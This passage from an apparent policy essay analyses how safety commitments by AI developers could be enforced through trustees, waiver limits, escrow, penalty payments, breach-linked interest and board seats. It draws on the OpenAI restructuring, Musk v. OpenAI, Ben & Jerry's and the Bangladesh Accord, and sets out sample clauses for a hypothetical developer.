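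The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review OpenAI's work and stop the release of a product. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured, and considers this rule the most important. It also points out that OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have left a separate nonprofit with no explicit connection to safety.

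Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's failed dismissal of Altman mostly supports his point, though it might count as an attempt to impose those values.

The two boards can also overlap. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, would not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The other directors may sit on both boards and would then be supervising themselves. The foundation also has a financial interest, since each 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $1.3 billion at the 2025 valuation. If the foundation held OpenAI's bonds,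 its votes would not count under section 316, because it controls the company.

The foundation does have some advantages as an enforcer. A committee that can stop a release doesn't have to prove a breach first, and the foundation has access to OpenAI's models and employees, which most outside enforcers lack. But it owns a quarter of the company, so it is better placed to prevent a bad decision than to punish OpenAI for one.

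The attorneys general are the obvious people to enforce the undertakings themselves. Delaware's attorney general must get advance notice of significant governance changes, and both have said they are willing to act. They can also choose not to act, which is close to a bondholder majority's power to waive a breach but requires no vote. Both are elected, and their successors may have different priorities.

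### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and that its leaders had enriched themselves. He wanted Sam Altman removed and the restructuring undone. He also sought money, though reports differ on whether the maximum was $134 billion or $150 billion.

In May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The verdict form covered only the time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*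 (2026). SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal and that an antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft was still unresolved.

The verdict therefore didn't establish whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, or whether a donor may enforce that purpose when the attorneys general have chosen to negotiate. It does show how hard it is for a donor to act once they have done so. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials, and she had earlier refused to block the restructuring while the case continued.

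Musk also owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Windstream made much the same accusation against Aurelius. The enforcer's motive did not determine the result in either case.

Windstream also raised the more important issue of delay, but Furman replied that a party doesn't lose a contractual right just by being slow to use it, and New York generally allows six years for contract claims. An AI developer can hide a breach for years, so its agreement should allow plenty of time to sue. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 agree to allow up to 20 years.

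### Wexcombe's control clause

These terms make it easy to start enforcement and hard to stop it. They are a proposal, and the figures are invented.

> 1. Either Enforcer may require the Trustee to open an inquiry, and nobody may stop it.
> 2. The Trustee may excuse a breach that Wexcombe reported before anyone else raised it. For any other breach, a waiver or an order to stop a case needs the Trustee's written recommendation and six votes from a nine-member Panel, which an independent polling firm will draw by lot for that decision only. Wexcombe and each Enforcer may address the Panel.
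> 3. Nobody may recommend or vote on a waiver if they would gain or lose more than $10,000 from Wexcombe's success or failure.
> 4. If the Trustee or an Enforcer changes after the Trustee has alleged a breach, the new Trustee must continue the case unless a Panel waives the breach under clause 2.
> 5. Nobody may waive these breaches:
>    - releasing a model above the Cyber Threshold without the finding that the Testers must make;
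>    - leaving a model or training run off a list or certificate, unless a Reviewer finds that it was an honest mistake;
>    - hiding or destroying evidence, or refusing access that the Trustee is entitled to;
>    - punishing anyone for reporting a breach or answering the Trustee's questions;
>    - failing to refill the fund.
> 6. The Trustee will publish every waiver, with its reasons, within ten days.
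> 7. The Trustee may sue over a breach for ten years after it happens.

Clause 5 protects Wexcombe's promises from waiver, much as section 316(b) protects payments. An untested release endangers people who have no vote, so nobody should be able to waive that breach on their behalf. The other breaches on the list would leave the Panel without reliable information or the Trustee without money, and a waiver means little if the company has concealed what the voters are waiving.

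The list should stay short because it can keep a lawsuit going even when breaking the commitment was sensible. If Wexcombe released an untested model to help hospitals fight off an attack, nobody could tell the Trustee to drop the case. A court could take the emergency into account, but Wexcombe would still have to go through the lawsuit.

Clause 4 deals with a gap in the trust's terms. The two Enforcers can replace the Trustee together, so without it Wexcombe could have ended a case by persuading both of them to appoint someone more agreeable. Clause 3 covers people who are betting against Wexcombe as well as its investors. Both groups may still bring evidence to the Trustee.

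The Panel's members will know little about AI, but they will answer a narrow question, as the jury did in Musk's case. The Trustee might describe the evidence in a way that suits its own recommendation, so clause 2 lets an Enforcer argue against it.

No Panel considers Wexcombe's $5 million offer. The January list left out a model, and the Reviewer couldn't confirm what the officers knew, so there is no finding of an honest mistake. The Trustee can accept the corrected list, which Wexcombe must provide anyway, but it can't drop the case in return.

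## Remedies when there is no debt to call in

The Trustee can't drop its case over January's list, but it still has to tell the court what remedy it wants. Correcting the list would be almost no burden to Wexcombe, so if that is the only consequence of hiding a model, Wexcombe has little reason to disclose the next one.

A bond trustee has a much stronger remedy, called acceleration. If the shipping company breaks a covenant and doesn't cure the breach in time, the trustee can demand the whole $500 million immediately. Few borrowers can raise that much at short notice, so the threat alone often makes them negotiate. Wexcombe owes the public no money that the Trustee could call in, so the Trustee needs other remedies, and existing law limits each of them. How those limits would apply to an AI safety commitment is mostly inference.

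### Why damages would be small

Damages for breach of contract are supposed to put the wronged party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The Trustee itself loses nothing when Wexcombe hides a model, so a court might award it only one dollar.

The public loses something too, but it is hard to recover compensation for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing an untested model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is $10 million, or $2 for each of five million people. If no attack follows, none of them can show a loss. If one does, the victims have lost far more than $2, but they must show that the attackers used this model and that testing would have prevented the attack.

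Standing is another obstacle to suing over risk alone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose files the agency had never sent to anyone couldn't claim damages, although people at risk of future harm can sometimes seek a court order to prevent it.

A court could instead base the remedy on what the company gained. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had knowingly risked taking more than its share of a river. The Supreme Court made it pay $3.7 million for Kansas's loss and another $1.8 million out of its own profit. Courts seldom take profits in ordinary contract cases, so an agreement should state that Wexcombe will give up any gains from a breach.

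### Publication and court orders

The Trustee can publish a finding within days and without going to court. It must keep trade secrets confidential and avoid defaming anyone, though true statements aren't defamatory. The bigger weakness is that publication works only if readers can respond. The hospital group might stop buying Wexcombe's model, but little happened to the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, even though anyone could see which ones they were.

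A court can order a company to do what it promised, or issue an injunction forbidding it to do something. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a federal court grants a permanent injunction only if the claimant has suffered irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't compensate for. The court must also find that the injunction would be fair to both sides and wouldn't harm the public. To stop a release before trial, the Trustee would have to show that it will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely.

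Uncertainty about the harm therefore helps the Trustee argue that money is no substitute for testing, but makes it harder to show that harm is likely. The parties can agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware's Court of Chancery usually accepts such a clause, while federal courts often treat it as only one piece of evidence.

Judges also prefer orders they won't have to supervise. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket keep trading under a long lease, partly because the parties might have kept coming back to court to argue about compliance. An order to maintain adequate safeguards would raise the same problem, unlike an order to publish a list by a set date.

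An early injunction can be expensive as well. The claimant normally has to put up security to cover the defendant's losses in case the defendant turns out to be right. If a two-week delay costs Wexcombe $10 million, as assumed earlier, a two-month delay would cost it over $40 million, which is twice the Trustee's fund.

### Ben & Jerry's against its owners

A long dispute over the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has tested both injunctions and claims for money. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board "primary responsibility" for its social mission. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked in writing, according to Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). (This court filing gives the plaintiffs' side, but it quotes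 the agreement.)

Ben & Jerry's board voted to end sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, Avi Zinger, who would continue those sales. Ben & Jerry's sued on 5 July 2022, and Judge Andrew Carter refused an injunction on 22 August (DiNapoli and Stempel 2022). Ben & Jerry's had argued that Zinger might launch products with the opposite political message and confuse customers. Carter called this harm "too speculative" because Zinger would first have to introduce new products, give them a message and market them that way, according to the order as quoted by Legal Insurrection (2022), a blog hostile to the board. Unilever also said the sale had closed before the lawsuit began, according to Food Dive.

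A safety trustee would face much the same objection. Before an untested model hurts anyone, somebody has to get access to it, find a weakness in its safeguards and carry out an attack. The Trustee would need evidence for each step, such as test results showing how often attacks succeed. It would also have to move fast, because Wexcombe need only give its Testers a model 45 days before release, and Judge Carter took 48 days to refuse the injunction. A temporary restraining order, which a court can issue within days, might hold off the release in the meantime, but only if the Trustee knows that the model exists.

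The parties settled in December 2022. According to the foundation's filing, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority, to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and, under an amendment, to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. In November 2024, Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza. In its complaint, it pointed out that Unilever hadn't stayed neutral on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as Fortune (2024) reported.

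Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and term limits that counted years already served, and six of the eight members of Ben & Jerry's board left, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. The independent directors say this was a removal forbidden by the merger agreement. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* quotes Magnum as saying that the changes follow the agreement and are standard corporate governance.

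On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). The directors had argued that if they couldn't sue for the company, only Unilever or the chief executive it appointed could, so Unilever would in effect have to sue itself. The judge acknowledged a tension in the agreement but found that it listed the board's powers exhaustively and that these "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s" (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026)).

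The claims about missed payments survived, including one for $2.5 million under the settlement and one for the yearly payments to Canaan. The former directors can also still challenge the new eligibility rules. Nobody has proved any of these claims yet, but those based on promises of a definite sum got further than those based on a general authority over the company's mission. Wexcombe's Trustee is better placed than the directors were, because it signed the contract itself and clause 6 gives it the right to sue.

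A court win may also come too late to protect the people doing the enforcing. Within days of the ruling, Ben & Jerry's had named three new directors and signalled that it would replace its foundation (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Co-founder Ben Cohen thinks the appointments were improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement. The foundation had already warned in July that its work was at risk without Magnum's money, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

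In September, Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive behaviour and of benefiting improperly from her role. Her lawyer called this a campaign to intimidate her. She has also sued for defamation, and in October a federal judge said he was unlikely to dismiss that claim (Eslinger 2026, *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY*). Whether or not the accusations are true, individuals who enforce a promise against a large company can expect to need their own lawyers. Wexcombe's fund covers the Trustee and its experts against claims, and it should cover the Enforcers' representatives too.

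Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now wonder whether the independent board was ever designed to last. The board lasted more than two decades, but it depended on an owner that could change the bylaws and controlled the money.

### Factory repairs in Bangladesh

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Clothing brands and unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, under which independent engineers inspected factories and set deadlines for repairs. The brands promised to make their suppliers carry out the repairs and to help make the work affordable. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, a private hearing before judges the parties help to choose.

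The unions IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*, the unions alleged that one of the brands hadn't required its factories to fix hazards in time, which left thousands of workers in danger. The brands objected that the claims were inadmissible, but the cases went ahead.

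Both brands settled. The first agreed in December 2017 to make substantial funds available for repairs, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Settlement agreement reached with one fashion brand in arbitration case* (2017). The second settled in January 2018 for $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory, plus $300,000 for a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. Together, the settlements covered over 200 factories (LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018)). The tribunal formally ended the cases in July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018)).

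The unions reported that the brands had met all the terms. In IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, UNI's general secretary argues that the cases prove the Accord can hold companies accountable. That slightly overstates the result, because the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken its promises. But the unions did get money for repairs, and no one has got as much from an AI developer for breaking a safety framework.

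Several features of the Accord probably helped. The unions had signed it, so they could enforce it in their own right. The engineers' reports supplied dated evidence of each hazard. The settlement money went towards removing the fire risk, so the unions didn't have to calculate what a slightly higher risk was worth to each worker. An AI developer could similarly pay to warn the people exposed, search for misuse and repair its safeguards.

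The Accord also had weaknesses. Each case took more than a year, while the workers stayed in the factories. According to Freshfields, the tribunal refused to name the brands publicly, partly because the Accord kept links between particular brands and suppliers confidential. Customers therefore couldn't avoid the two brands. To use publication as a remedy, a safety agreement has to permit it explicitly.

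### How large a payment must be

The contract sets in advance the sum the company must pay into a safety fund for each breach, which avoids a dispute over damages.

To deter a breach, the payment has to be larger than what the company expects to gain, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If a breach gains *G*, the chance of detection is *p* and the payment is *S*, the company has a financial reason to comply only if

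*pS* > *G*.

Suppose a forbidden release would be worth $500 million to Wexcombe and the Trustee would have a 40 percent chance of detecting it. To deter the release, the payment must exceed $1.25 billion, because a 40 percent chance of paying $1.25 billion is an expected penalty of $500 million, equal to the gain. At the same detection rate, California's statutory maximum of $1 million per violation would be an expected penalty of $400,000.

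This formula assumes that Wexcombe keeps the $500 million even if the Trustee catches it. If it has to give up the gain as well, the condition becomes

*p*(*S* + *G*) > *G*.

The extra payment then needs to exceed only $750 million. Better detection reduces it much further. If the Trustee catches 80 percent of breaches, $125 million is enough. A few good reviewers may therefore do as much for deterrence as several hundred million dollars of penalties. (The calculation leaves out harm to Wexcombe's reputation, which would lower these figures, and the chance that the Trustee loses in court, which would raise them. It also treats the gain as money, although part of it may be a lead over rivals that Wexcombe can't hand back.)

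Such payments can be hard to enforce under American law. Courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten a company into performing. Under section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, they compare the sum with the expected or actual loss and consider how hard the loss is to prove. The deterrence formula starts from the company's gain, so a sum based on it may look like a penalty.

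English law has been more permissive since *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015). A motorist overstayed in a free car park and objected to an £85 charge. The operator had lost nothing, but the Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping drivers to the time limit and the amount wasn't out of proportion to that interest. A safety trustee's interest in preventing an untested release is at least as legitimate.

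If Wexcombe's agreement uses American law, the parties should write down their estimate of the public's loss when they sign. In the earlier example of investors tempted to waive a breach, the expected loss was $1 billion, and $125 million looks modest by comparison. A court might object that the Trustee bears none of this loss. Payments based on the cost of finding and fixing the problem would be easier to defend, though they may be too small to deter.

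The Trustee also has to collect the money. Wexcombe could place it in escrow with a bank, which would pay it out on receiving a specified document, such as a Reviewer's final report. Payment then takes days instead of years, and if Wexcombe disputes it, Wexcombe has to sue to get the money back. Escrow doesn't avoid the rule against penalties, and other creditors may fight over the money if Wexcombe goes bankrupt. Escrow also ties up cash. If Wexcombe could earn 5 percent elsewhere, keeping $125 million in escrow would cost it $6.25 million a year, and keeping $1.25 billion there would cost it $62.5 million a year.

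### Interest that rises after a breach

A developer may owe investors a lot of money even if it owes the public none. Its bonds could pay more interest if it breaks a safety commitment, just as sustainability-linked bonds pay more if the company misses an environmental or social target.

The Italian energy company Enel promised to reduce its direct emissions to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by the end of 2023. It reported 160, and blamed measures to keep coal plants running during the gas crisis. The interest rate on the affected bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. Missing the target changed the price of the debt but wasn't a default, and no trustee had to prove that the miss had hurt anyone. Because the increase is part of the price, it is less vulnerable to the rule against penalties than a sum payable for breach.

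A quarter of a point is also a common increase for other companies' bonds, but it adds only €2.5 million a year to the interest on €1 billion of debt. In an early study of these bonds, *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), Kölbel and Lambillon found that companies often saved more from the lower interest investors accepted on bonds with a target than they would have paid for missing it. In the World Bank paper *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022), Ul Haq and Doumbia noted that late target dates and options to repay early shrink the penalty. These findings concern the first few years of a new market, when investors may have been unusually generous, but they give little reason to think that the standard increase changes what companies do.

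It would matter even less to a leading AI developer. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. An increase of a quarter of a percentage point on $10 billion of bonds would cost $25 million a year, about three hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. For the extra interest to reach the earlier calculation's $1.25 billion over five years, the rate would have to rise by 2.5 percentage points, ten times the usual increase.

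Anthropic has already signed a debt agreement with a gap of that size. An exhibit to its S-1 sets out up to $42 billion of notes that Broadcom will accept in place of cash for chip rent. According to Rijo, notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent. On the full $42 billion, the extra four points would add $1.68 billion in interest in the first year. Developers and their lenders are therefore willing to agree to much higher interest after a breach. They could define a similar period that begins when a trustee establishes a serious breach of a safety commitment.

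The Broadcom notes would need other changes to work this way. The higher rate applies to notes issued during the period, so a developer that had finished borrowing wouldn't pay it. Anthropic also adds the interest to what it owes instead of paying it each quarter, which would delay the penalty. And Broadcom supplies the chips, so it might prefer to forgive a breach that helped its customer grow.

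With ordinary bonds, the extra interest would go to investors, who aren't the people at risk. This would give investors a reason to look for breaches, as Aurelius did. But a majority of them could usually waive the term, and they might sell that waiver to the developer. The contract should let only the safety trustee decide whether a breach has occurred, and send at least half of the extra interest to a safety fund.

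A developer's reason to agree is less clear. A company with $131 billion can afford to refuse. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so Anthropic may need lenders for a long time. The most likely opportunity is a large new bond issue in which several big investors ask for the same term.

### Seats on the board

A breach can also change who sits on the company's board. The New York Stock Exchange expects holders of listed preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend, to be able to elect at least two directors if the company misses six quarterly dividends. Wexcombe's charter could similarly let the Trustee appoint a director after repeated breaches. A charter can make this happen automatically, within days.

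The new director would see the board's papers and could question the chief executive, but couldn't take orders from the Trustee or outvote the other directors. The seat would mainly make a third breach harder to hide. Stockholders might change the charter to remove the seat, so removing it should require the Trustee's consent.

| Remedy | Trigger | Speed | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Finding of breach | Days | Confidentiality and defamation |
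| Order to perform | Court finds a breach | Months, sometimes years | Courts avoid long supervision |
| Order to stop a release | Likely breach and likely harm | Days to weeks | Irreparable harm; security for losses |
| Agreed sum | Breach listed in the contract | Months if disputed | Rule against penalties |
| Escrow | Document named in the contract | Days | Rule against penalties; bankruptcy |
| Higher interest | Trustee certifies a breach | Next interest date | Lenders may waive it |
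| Board seat | Repeated breaches | Days, if automatic | Must be in the charter; directors' duties |

The speeds are estimates, and the last two rows describe how the terms could work for an AI developer.

### Remedies too severe to use

A trustee could respond to these limits by demanding a huge penalty for any breach, but people are less willing to use a remedy that does more damage. The EU can fine euro countries up to 0.2 percent of their national income for failing to correct excessive deficits. In 2016, it found that Spain and Portugal hadn't taken effective action to correct theirs, but it set both fines at zero. The judges in the UnitedHealth case may have been similarly reluctant.

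The expected penalty for a breach is *puS*, where *p* is the chance of detecting the breach, *u* is the chance that the Trustee will use the remedy once it is detected, and *S* is the size of the penalty. If the chance of detection is 40 percent, a $2 billion penalty that the Trustee would dare to use one time in five has an expected value of $160 million. A $500 million penalty that it would always use has an expected value of $200 million, so it deters more.

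Severe remedies can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If Wexcombe had to withdraw its model overnight, hospitals that relied on it might have to postpone work, so the hospital group would be reluctant to press for enforcement. If a payment bankrupted Wexcombe, its model weights might go to a buyer who had made no safety commitments.

People may treat a very small penalty as a price. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they had paid for the extra time. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a developer might well regard $1 million as the fee for an early release. A payment should therefore never settle the matter by itself, and Wexcombe should still have to withdraw the model or publish the missing document.

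### Wexcombe's remedies clause

The terms below start with small remedies and keep the largest for a forbidden release. They are a proposal, and the figures are invented.

> 1. A "Finding" is a decision by the expert, a Reviewer's final report or a court judgment that Wexcombe has broken a promise. A court or two Reviewers working separately must make the Finding before Wexcombe pays more than $10 million.
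> 2. Within two working days of a Finding, the Trustee will publish the promise, the breach and Wexcombe's reply, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
> 3. If a document is still missing after the cure period, Wexcombe will pay $50,000 for each further day, up to $5 million.
> 4. If Wexcombe left a model or training run out of a list or certificate, it will correct the document within five working days, pay $10 million and fund monthly reviews for one year. If a Reviewer finds an honest mistake, Wexcombe need only correct it.
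> 5. If Wexcombe releases a model that it promised not to release, it will suspend access within 24 hours, give up all revenue from the model up to that point, pay to warn the people exposed and search for misuse, and pay a further $125 million. The Trustee may let hospitals and other essential services keep supervised access.
> 6. Payments will go to the charity named in the schedule, for defences against cyberattacks. The charity may not pay the Trustee or the Enforcers.
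> 7. Wexcombe will keep $150 million in escrow. The bank will pay any sum due five working days after it receives the Finding.
> 8. After a second Finding under clause 4 or 5 within three years, other than an honest mistake, the Trustee will appoint one of Wexcombe's directors. The appointment will end after two years without another such Finding.
> 9. Wexcombe accepts that a forbidden release would cause irreparable harm. The Trustee may ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to stop one, and Wexcombe will not ask for security above $100,000.
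> 10. Paying does not excuse Wexcombe from keeping a promise.

The $125 million in clause 5 comes from the calculation that assumed the Trustee would detect 80 percent of breaches, which is ambitious. If it detects fewer, it should try to improve detection before asking for a larger sum. Clause 9 may not bind a judge, who can still require more evidence or more security, but it leaves Wexcombe fewer points to dispute.

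January's list falls under clause 4, and the exception for honest mistakes does not apply, so the bank pays $10 million to the charity, the Trustee publishes the finding, and Wexcombe submits to a year of monthly reviews. Wexcombe had offered half as much to the Trustee's own fund. Clause 6 keeps these payments out of that fund so that the Trustee has no financial reason to make an accusation or accept a deal.
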